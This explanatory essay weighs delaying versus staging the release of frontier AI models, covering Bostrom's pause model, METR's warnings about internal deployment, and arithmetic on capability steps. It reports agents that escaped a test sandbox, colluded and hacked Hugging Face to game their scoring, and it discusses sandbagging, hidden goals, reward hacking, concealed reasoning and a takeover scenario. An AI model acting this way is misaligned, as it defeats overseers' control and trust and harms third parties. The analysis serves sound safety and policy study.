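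One argument for holding models back is that people hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they remove the messages and leave the faults. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, has the same weakness because it rewards faults that the raters overlook. In one case, an AI learned to hold a robotic hand in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be grasping it.

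Another problem is that nobody knows what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator and get one that works, without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of widespread use to appear, so no short laboratory test could have revealed it.

A commenter replied that Wentworth had set up a false choice between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still make the difference between success and failure. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them. He put the probability that trial and error fails for AGI close to 1. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth's main support came from Paul Christiano, who thinks the effect is much less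 important. Wentworth's examples show how trial and error can miss a danger, but they don't justify near-certainty that it will.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning unless people check them against reality, so researchers who stop experimenting may do worse. A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers starting with an AI that is more or less under control and carefully improving its willingness to accept correction, but its author thinks that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

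Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the starkest version of the argument in his *List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that people must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone, because failure would leave nobody to try again. He added that many of the problems won't appear in weaker systems. Critics have accepted that there is only one first critical try but argued that earlier attempts still teach something. The first astronauts to land on the Moon had never done it before, but earlier missions had tested much of what they relied on.

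In an online exchange, one critic of iterative deployment granted that raising the stakes gradually is much safer than giving a new model an unprecedented, high-stakes job, but doubted that developers would have the gradual option. The other side had proposed using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to limit how far each update could move a model from a version known to be safe. The critic thought this would protect against random errors but not against a system searching for harmful behaviour, because a model could change its behaviour completely in the one situation in a million where it can do the most damage and still barely change on average.

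The reply was that today's models learn most of their concepts in the first stage of training, before later training makes them pursue goals, so the later training may change those concepts fairly little. The critic thought this was a good point, but suspected that the concepts most closely tied to goals would change the most, and wanted someone to measure it. Whether small steps are available therefore depends partly on what such measurements show.

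Another argument for holding models back is that a moderate disaster may never come to serve as a warning. A future model might be able to do limited real-world harm but not yet defeat humanity. If it had long-term goals of its own, it might realise that causing harm would get it shut down. It could then hide its abilities and try to pass its goals to its successor through training data it helped write. Developers might make this worse by training away whatever bad behaviour they see. Reported incidents would then fall to zero, which would look like progress.

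This scenario can only happen if the model becomes good at deception before it becomes good at causing catastrophe, and if every other model with similar abilities holds off just as long, since one that acted early would raise the alarm. People could also raise the alarm by misusing a model that has no hidden goals and causing a moderate disaster. And if a model can deceive the whole public, withholding it won't reveal its goals to a smaller group of testers, so the scenario is a better argument against building such a model than against releasing it.

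### Leahy's reason for restraint

If the first serious failure could be final, developers need to learn restraint before it happens. This argument persuaded Leahy to keep his GPT-2 copy private. The MIRI researcher who made it to him thought, according to Shevlane, that publishing the copy would probably do little direct harm.

Holding back a weak model lets developers practise when they have little to lose. Leahy gave up some attention, whereas a company with a dangerous and valuable model might have to give up billions of dollars. Withholding the model would be harder for the company if nobody had ever done anything similar.

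But many people would have to follow such a norm. Shevlane notes that one major AI conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. With GPT-2, students had to follow the norm too, and the two at Brown University published their copy anyway. Companies can also abuse the norm by citing safety to protect their commercial secrets, which is how Leahy first interpreted OpenAI's decision. Crootof responds that a developer can withhold a model and still explain what it can do and why it is dangerous, so that outsiders can challenge weak excuses.

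Practising a pause too early can also backfire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help. OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as "outsized", which suggests the risk is real.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

In a working paper, Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

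He considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

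Waiting lets researchers reduce the risk, but people continue to die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. An initial risk of 20% gives these waits:

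| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once the real system exists, because researchers can then examine it and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown. A month's delay soon after the system is built therefore improves safety more than a month's delay beforehand, so the best plan in his models often includes a pause of a few months to a few years at that point. In some of them, it also includes speeding up development to get there sooner. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the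 system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for such a pause, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. Government bans could last longer, but they could also push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. He stresses that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

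The argument for a late pause depends heavily on the assumption of rapid safety progress, which nobody can test yet. Leaving out future generations also favours an early launch. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. His plan also requires researchers to run and study a very powerful system inside a company for months, so it depends on how dangerous an unreleased model can be.

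## The case against delaying release while development continues

People who hold the third position think that a pause inside a company, like the one Bostrom proposes, is more dangerous than it looks. They argue that an unreleased model can already do harm, and that a company that delays only the release can keep using the model to build a stronger one. They object to slowing release alone, but not to slowing the whole process.

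### Dangers that begin before release

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made the first part of this case in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that rely mainly on testing a model just before its release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing just before release is too late to prevent an employee's misuse or the model's sabotage during development, and it does little to prevent theft.

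METR also considers training harder to undo than release through an interface. A company can withdraw a model from its users, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. Acharya and Delaney add in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, and that these systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. They doubt that the industry's current security could keep out a determined government.

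METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, monitor that use, secure the weights, and tell the public how they handle the risks. It still thought testing before release was necessary. These recommendations don't support releasing sooner, because a company that releases a model still holds the weights and its staff still use it. Supporting earlier release would require a separate reason to think that delay makes things worse.

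### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never planned to release led a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it later described as a research prototype and deactivated. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the attack to the prototype.

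The attackers were agents, meaning separately running copies of the models, each with its own task. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 had made contact. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

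Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the outside investigation concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and did not check OpenAI's report. Most of what is known about the earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI. By its account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was leaving messages for others and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as several warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

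The incident supports METR's claim that unreleased models can be dangerous. Here, one reason was that OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses on released models. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) had noted in January that companies often run internal models with fewer restrictions, including versions that comply with any request, and give them access that no customer gets, such as the ability to start training runs.

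Outsiders also learned of the problem late. OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions since May, but the public learned this only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have found out even later. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He could be expected to take that view because his company's business is sharing AI models openly, but it was also the victim of this attack.

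It is much less clear that releasing the prototype would have prevented anything. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and developers that release models quickly also need such tests. Customers using a version with all its safeguards might never have seen the behaviour.

### How a delay widens the gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* gives a reason to think that delay itself does harm. The essay appeared in mid-2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The author tentatively advises against delaying public release unless companies also slow development and internal deployment.

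The argument starts with a company that uses a model for its own AI research, where it helps to build a more capable successor. The company releases the successor and, if nothing terrible happens, uses it for research too. At some point in this cycle, a successor may be able to take control from humans once people are using it widely. Testing that successor before release may not be enough, because its aims already depend on the model that helped to build it. If the earlier model did all the research and had aims of its own, or served the aims of a few people, it could have built a successor that shares those aims.

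*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 takes over AI research completely in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, whose aims conflict with humanity's. By December of that year, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030. The scenario proves nothing about real systems, but it illustrates how the chance to intervene could pass years before a catastrophe.

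The author also doubts that anyone could keep such a system unreleased permanently. It might pass the safety tests by pretending to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people who opposed its release. Companies and governments racing each other would badly want its help. It might escape, or thieves might steal the weights and release it.

Delaying release while development continues widens the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Suppose the best internal model improves by one unit a month. If the company releases each model two months late, the public is two units behind, and if it releases them six months late, the public is six units behind. If the internal models then make research three times as fast, the same six-month delay leaves the public 18 units behind, so the gap can grow even if the delay stays the same. The steps between public models grow if the company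 skips some models and later releases a much stronger one, but a fixed delay alone need not make them larger, since users may still get every model in turn.

A wide gap makes it harder for society to keep up. Kwon and Casper point out that users complain about a released model, independent researchers study it and the press covers it, whereas outsiders learn about an internal model only what the company chooses to tell them. The AI Futures author expects governments and the public to react too slowly if they can't see what the best systems do. The few people who can use those systems also gain power over everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, warns that a company whose AI rapidly improves itself could accumulate power undetected. The public would also go without better tools for understanding events and coordinating, and outside safety researchers would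 go without stronger models to study. Limited access might provide some of these benefits, but the AI Futures author guesses that it would miss most of them.

The essay makes two arguments that support different policies. The first, that an internal model shapes its successor's aims, is a reason to slow internal use but not to release the model, because the company can release a model and still use it to build the next one. The case for release depends on the second argument, that outsiders with access to strong models will understand the danger sooner and act on it. That is plausible, but the essay offers little evidence for it beyond the scenario.

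In the essay, the author thinks the best policy for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research would be to release them publicly before using them for that research. Outsiders could then find faults before the model influenced its successor. The author concedes that internal use might help a company judge whether a model's aims are safe, but would prefer such use to start with less critical work. Few companies would volunteer to release first, since they would be giving competitors their best research tool before using it themselves.

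### Misuse, rivals and the defenders' head start

The author takes several objections seriously. The first is misuse, since a public release helps criminals as well as defenders. At the time, Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public for four months. The author thought it should have released the model soon after training, because models at that level posed little risk of a global catastrophe. The first models with a real chance of enabling one are harder to justify releasing quickly, and the author accepts that delaying them would probably reduce the danger in the short term.

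Over one to five years the effect is less clear, since early release would show people what the models can do and let more defenders prepare. The effect may also differ between biological and computer attacks. Defending against a biological weapon is probably harder, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much, whereas security staff need many of the same answers as hackers. In the longer term, a future superintelligence may invent the worst weapons. Specific defences built today would then matter less than how well society had handled the arrival of powerful AI.

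The table gives the author's judgements, assuming that development and internal use continue during the delay.

| Risk | Period | Likely effect of delaying release |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse by people | Weeks to months | Lowers the risk |
| Catastrophic misuse by people | About one to five years | Unclear |
| Catastrophic misuse, including of weapons not yet invented | Longer term | Probably raises the risk |
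| Takeover by an AI with its own aims | Until AI can take over | Probably raises the risk |
| Extreme concentration of power | Until AI can take over | Probably raises the risk |

On this account, release looks better unless someone cares mainly about misuse over the next few weeks or months. But this argument predates the attack on Hugging Face. The attack wasn't a catastrophe, but it showed that a strong model without its usual safeguards could break into a real company, which makes short-term misuse a stronger objection to release than it seemed in June. The attack also suggests that a delay can't help for long, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

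The author thinks the biggest disadvantage of release may be that it helps rivals' research. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own work, or train their models on its answers (distillation). This speeds up AI progress and shrinks the leading company's lead. A smaller lead spreads power more evenly, but it also leaves less time for the kind of pause Bostrom has in mind. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this disadvantage, but doesn't estimate the size of either. Companies might reduce the problem by blocking requests for help with advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

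Some people would deliberately keep a wide gap between a company's best models and those it releases to the public. The company would release only models that add nothing to what the public can already get elsewhere, and give its best ones to defenders. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. The AI Futures author admits that this strategy might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term. But it would take discipline and cost the company a great deal of revenue. If a rival then released something much stronger, or the company itself gave in, the public would face the whole jump in capability at once, with little preparation.

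A delay may also help indirectly by making it easier to slow development later. The author thinks this is quite possible and asks people who support delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. A long delay also leaves a company with less money to spend on its next model, because a company earns back much of what it spent on a model in the first months after release, before competitors catch up. The essay therefore probably overstates how freely development can continue during a delay.

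After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed not only a release but also training runs for its most advanced models, and it began requiring monitoring for internal tests in which strong models use tools. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would also cover internal use, with government evaluators testing models before internal use and before release. Rules like these fit the AI Futures advice better than rules that apply only at release, which the author fears may do more harm than good.

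### Letting competitors and researchers use internal models

A company could also narrow the gap without releasing anything to the public. Under a proposal called internal model transparency, any company that starts using a model internally would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too.

The aim of releasing models without delay is to make automated AI research less profitable. Suppose that Anthropic has the best model for writing code and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better scientific one and overtake DeepMind. If DeepMind had access to the same coding model, it could combine that model with its own data and stay ahead. Anthropic would then gain less from a model that speeds up research, and every company would have less reason to race to build one. Competitors might also find faults that the developer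 had missed, as they might have with OpenAI's prototype.

Companies have shown how much they would dislike this. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, while still selling it to other customers, because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

A regulator would also have trouble checking that companies complied. A company could share a weakened copy, charge competitors an absurd price, or keep its best model secret. Supporters reply that access to a model is easier to check than data centres or every new research idea, but this is true only for models the regulator knows about. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal models exist, and a regulator cannot compare a shared copy with a model it doesn't know about. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each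 country would have to trust that the other had declared its best system. An American rule on its own would be simpler, but Chinese companies could carry on automating their research while American ones gave up some of their lead.

The objection about rivals also applies to this proposal. Companies that had fallen behind would suddenly have better research tools, so AI as a whole would probably advance faster at first. The proposal's supporters are betting that weaker incentives would eventually outweigh this speedup.

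A more cautious version would give perhaps ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access, for safety work only. Misuse would be easier to control among so few people, but competitors could still learn from them which lines of research were working. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that, instead of giving access, companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Outsiders would then know roughly how wide the gap is, but they would have to take the company's word for it.

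### Staff who doubt that the best models can be released

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought it would be safe to release them. By November 2026, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

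These claims rest on more than two dozen sources, none of whom Mills named. The article describes them as familiar with the internal debates, so they may not all be employees, and their number doesn't show how common the doubts are among staff. The same unnamed sources also claim that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or make up a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

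There is firmer evidence that the internal models are unusually capable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. But skill in mathematics is only indirect evidence that a model would be dangerous to release.

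An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. METR had made essentially the same argument almost two years earlier. Anthropic also pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Delaying training slows development itself, so it meets the condition in *Beware delaying public deployment*, at least for that model.

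Some people would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products that draw on them for business, science and mathematics. This plan resembles OpenAI's earlier idea of releasing tools made by an AI instead of the AI itself. Customers would get many of the benefits, and criminals and competitors would find it harder to exploit the full model. But Business Today's *Stop training new models* notes that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. Outsiders could judge the model only by the products, while the company's staff kept using it to build the next one, and the gap between internal and public models would become permanent.

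## How the size of a capability step changes the risk

The case for early release and the case against delay both rest on the assumption that one large step does more harm than several small steps that add up to the same increase. This is true only under some conditions, which we can work out with simple arithmetic.

### Twelve points in one release or in twelve

The following example is made up, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a single scale could measure both what AI models enable people to do and how well society can cope with it. The difference between the two is the gap.

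Society's defences here include any kind of adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability when a given range of people have it. For instance, a company worried about AI-written phishing messages could hide its employees' contact details, train them to spot fake messages, or keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief can't be sure which stolen documents are real.

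The example makes these assumptions:

- A company's best internal model improves by one point per period for 12 periods. The company can release every improvement at once or save several up for a larger release.
- Defences start level with capability and respond only to models that the company has released.
- The harm in each period is the square of the gap, so a gap twice as wide does four times the harm.

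If defences catch up fully between releases, each gap lasts one period. A single 12-point release then causes 12² = 144 units of harm, while twelve one-point releases cause 12 × 1² = 12 units in total. In general, dividing the 12 points into n equal releases results in 144/n units of harm.

Full catch-up is optimistic. Suppose instead that defences close only a quarter of the gap in each period. Then

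next gap = 0.75 × last gap + new step.

After a single 12-point release, the gap is 12 points in the first period, 9 in the second and 6.75 in the third, and it keeps shrinking. The harm in those periods is 144, 81 and about 46 units, and it adds up to about 329 by the time the gap has closed. With twelve one-point releases, the gap grows from 1 point to 1.75 to 2.31, reaches 3.87 at the last release, and then shrinks. The total harm is about 139 units.

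If the one-point releases continued indefinitely, the gap would settle at the width where defences close exactly as much in each period as the new release adds:

steady gap = step size ÷ catch-up rate = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

The table adds some schedules in between. In every row the public has all 12 points by the twelfth period.

| Number of releases | Points in each | Harm with full catch-up | Harm if defences close a quarter of the gap per period |
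|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 329 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 194 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 163 |
| 4 | 3 | 36 | 152 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 144 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 139 |

With full catch-up, the single release does twelve times as much harm as the series of twelve, but with slow catch-up it does only 2.4 times as much. Slow defences haven't caught up with earlier models when the next one arrives, so the small steps add up. Most of this smaller benefit comes from the first few divisions. Splitting one release into two prevents 135 units of harm, whereas going from six releases to twelve prevents only about 5. If defences are slow, a company that already releases fairly often gains little by releasing more often.

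### When small steps don't help

These results depend heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the gap. If harm is instead proportional to the gap, the number of steps makes no difference, because each point does the same harm whether it arrives alone or with others. One 12-point release and twelve one-point releases both do 12 units of harm if defences catch up fully, and 48 units if defences are slow. If a narrow gap already does most of the damage and widening it adds little, small steps are worse, because society suffers that initial damage with every release.

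Harm could grow faster than the gap. A wider gap may increase both the number of people who can carry out an attack and the share of attacks that succeed, and doubling both would quadruple the number of successful attacks. But losses from scams might rise only in proportion to the number of convincing messages. How harm grows probably depends on its type, so small steps may help a lot with some types and hardly at all with others.

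Small risks also add up over a long series of releases, as in the earlier example of a developer with 20 releases. With a fixed 1% chance of an irreversible error per release, twelve releases carry a risk of about 11%. A fixed chance makes sense for mistakes that depend little on the size of the step, such as accidentally publishing the weights. Other errors are probably less likely when the new model is closer to a familiar one. If the chance were 1% for a 12-point release and fell in proportion to the size of the step, twelve one-point releases would carry a total risk of about 1%. If the chance fell with the square of the step size, the total would be less than 0.1%.

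Suppose instead that any model above 10.5 points can cause a catastrophe. A company releasing one point at a time will cross that threshold with its eleventh release unless it stops first, while a company making a single 12-point release will cross it immediately. The small steps help only if the model at 10 points shows warning signs, people recognise them and the company stops. If there is a 60% chance of all three, the chance of crossing the threshold falls to 40%.

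OpenAI's experience suggests that such warnings may be unreliable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki wrote that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity score fell below 0.8. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better prediction. Pachocki wrote that nobody could clearly have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at that level.

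According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it moved to a model with a perplexity of about 0.76 and a rush of important results followed. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A small improvement in prediction can therefore be a large step in what people can do with a model. Tests for a particular danger might give earlier warning than perplexity does, but only if somebody has thought of that danger.

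### Small steps at a faster pace

Pace is how much capability increases over a given time, regardless of the number of releases. A company can take smaller steps while increasing its pace, and these two changes have opposite effects on the gap.

Suppose the company develops twice as fast, making two one-point releases per period and finishing in six periods instead of twelve. Each release is the same size as before, but defences have half as much time to respond to each one. If we count the two releases in each period together, the steady gap doubles from 4 to 8. Total harm rises from about 139 units to about 204.

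That is more than the 194 units from two six-point releases at the original pace. In this example, frequent small releases during fast development do more harm than rare large ones during slower development. A company therefore can't show it is being cautious just by pointing out that each model is only slightly better than the last.

The risk depends on the pace of releases relative to the speed of defence. If the new models also helped defenders to close half of the gap per period instead of a quarter, the steady gap would return to 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. AI might well help programmers to repair software faster, but it is less likely to make a parliament pass laws twice as fast. The same series of releases could therefore be slow enough for software repairs but too fast for legislation.

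### Giving defenders the model first

A company can also reduce the gap by letting defenders use a model before everyone else. In the example with slow defences, giving defenders access one period early cuts the first public gap from 12 to 9. Harm in the first period of public use falls from 144 units to 81, and total harm falls from about 329 to about 185. That is slightly better than splitting the release in two. With twelve one-point releases, giving defenders each model one period early cuts total harm from 139 to about 78.

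These figures are based on the assumptions that no attacker gets the model early and that defenders prepare as well during limited access as they would after a public release. Neither is certain. A thief could steal the model by breaking into just one of the organisations that hold it, and the chosen firms may protect their own systems while schools, small businesses and everyone else wait.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more detailed version for cybersecurity. In its mathematical game, a laboratory decides how long to give defenders a new model before attackers can use it. The defender then has to find a software flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, and it can also build an exploit by studying the defender's patch.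 Each side attempts one action per week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses.

Using the average probabilities for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks to produce an exploit, and a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 12 weeks and the defender usually finishes first. With GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, the defender needs about 35 weeks and the attacker about 39, so better AI speeds up both sides but helps the attacker more.

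In the full game, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 when both sides had GPT-4o to 0.34 when both had Mythos Preview, while the defender's overall losses hardly changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the losses fell by more than a quarter. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would not have given defenders this advantage, because both sides would have stayed on the older model.

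For the release of Mythos Preview, the best period of defender-only access was 12 weeks with one software flaw and 24 weeks with two. A larger improvement in capability calls for a longer head start if everything else stays the same, but the best head start also depends on how fast defenders work. The move from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini was a smaller step on this scale, yet its typical best head start in repeated runs with one flaw was 25 weeks, because defenders using those models worked more slowly.

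The exact figure of 24 weeks is not very reliable. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimated the chances of success from published test results. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose how much each week of delay hurts the laboratory, and they picked a value from the range in which a limited head start comes out best. When they varied the estimated chances of success, a head start still beat immediate public release in 80% to 95% of the runs. The general conclusion is therefore more reliable than the 24-week figure, at least for a game in which the laboratory can tell defenders from attackers.

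### When a release adds too little to be worth staging

Some people who take misuse seriously still doubt that staged release matters much if new models rarely go far beyond what people can already use. The example supports them. With full catch-up, splitting a 12-point release in two prevents 72 units of harm, but splitting a one-point release in two prevents only half a unit. Running two releases may cost about the same in both cases.

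They also consider staged release unnecessary if a developer does everything else well. The developer would need tests that bring out a model's dangerous abilities, a safety margin in case those tests miss something, safeguards that users can't easily bypass, and monitoring of how people use and fine-tune the model. When they made this argument, no developer seemed to be doing all of this well, so starting with a narrow release still had some value.

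They tentatively recommended concentrating on models that might be noticeably better than any released model at some task useful for misuse. A developer would first offer such a model without fine-tuning and without software that lets it carry out long tasks. Alternatively, the developer could give fuller access to trusted users, or to a group small enough to watch closely.

This argument was stronger when no model had come near a dangerous level. According to Landolt and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-stage network break-in. Even a small step can matter a great deal when models are close to a dangerous level. The argument is still a good reason not to stage every release, and to judge each model by its marginal risk.

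### Economic models of gradual adoption

Economists have studied the related problem of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that use it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

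Society learns about the danger just by waiting. In one numerical example, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. A planner should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

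In the example, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the yearly damage in a sector is one to five times the sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A better technology can spread more slowly, partly because its greater capability makes a disaster worse and partly because rapid future growth makes the benefits lost to a short delay relatively small. The example discounts future losses by 4% a year, so a permanent loss is worth about 71 times its first year's amount if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times that first year's amount if it grows by 3.8%. The 60-year result therefore depends heavily on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

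In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that waiting is enough to learn whether AI is harmful. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the planner more likely to find out before the second. Gans calls this "learning by doing", as opposed to "lab learning", which requires no adoption.

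An example with numbers invented here to fit his equations shows the difference. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage of 4 per period. Next period's results count for 90% as much as this period's. Without any learning, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance that AI is harmful is below 25%. The table shows how much the planner should adopt in the first period.

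| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | None | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | None | 100% | None |

At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But the planner then knows whether AI is harmful and can abandon it if so, which is worth 0.63. If adoption can be reversed, the trial is therefore worthwhile, as it is with these numbers for any chance of harm up to about 39%. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft would give 61%, but it has a minus sign where the draft's derivation gives a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, and a mildly pessimistic one should try AI on a limited scale.

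If a planner can learn about AI in the lab, there is no reason to adopt it faster to learn, and irreversibility gives an optimist a reason to wait. But Gans points out that lab tests may miss how people change their behaviour in response to AI. A test might show that a chatbot can write school essays without showing whether pupils end up learning less or find new ways to learn. He adds that a society that invests in limiting the damage from AI has less need to rush adoption to find out what that damage is.

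Releasing a model through an interface resembles reversible adoption, and publishing its weights resembles irreversible adoption. But both economic models concern how widely people use a technology, whereas a capability step concerns how powerful it is. The economic models therefore support gradually widening access more directly than they support releasing a long series of slightly better AI models. The decades in Acemoglu and Lensman's example are also little help in deciding how many months a developer should wait between releases.

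Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) address pace more directly in *Technology Speed Limits*. They combine learning by doing with learning by waiting, and assume that a company can scale its technology up but not back down. They also assume that the company cares less about possible harm than society does, or gains more from success. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as regulators learn more.

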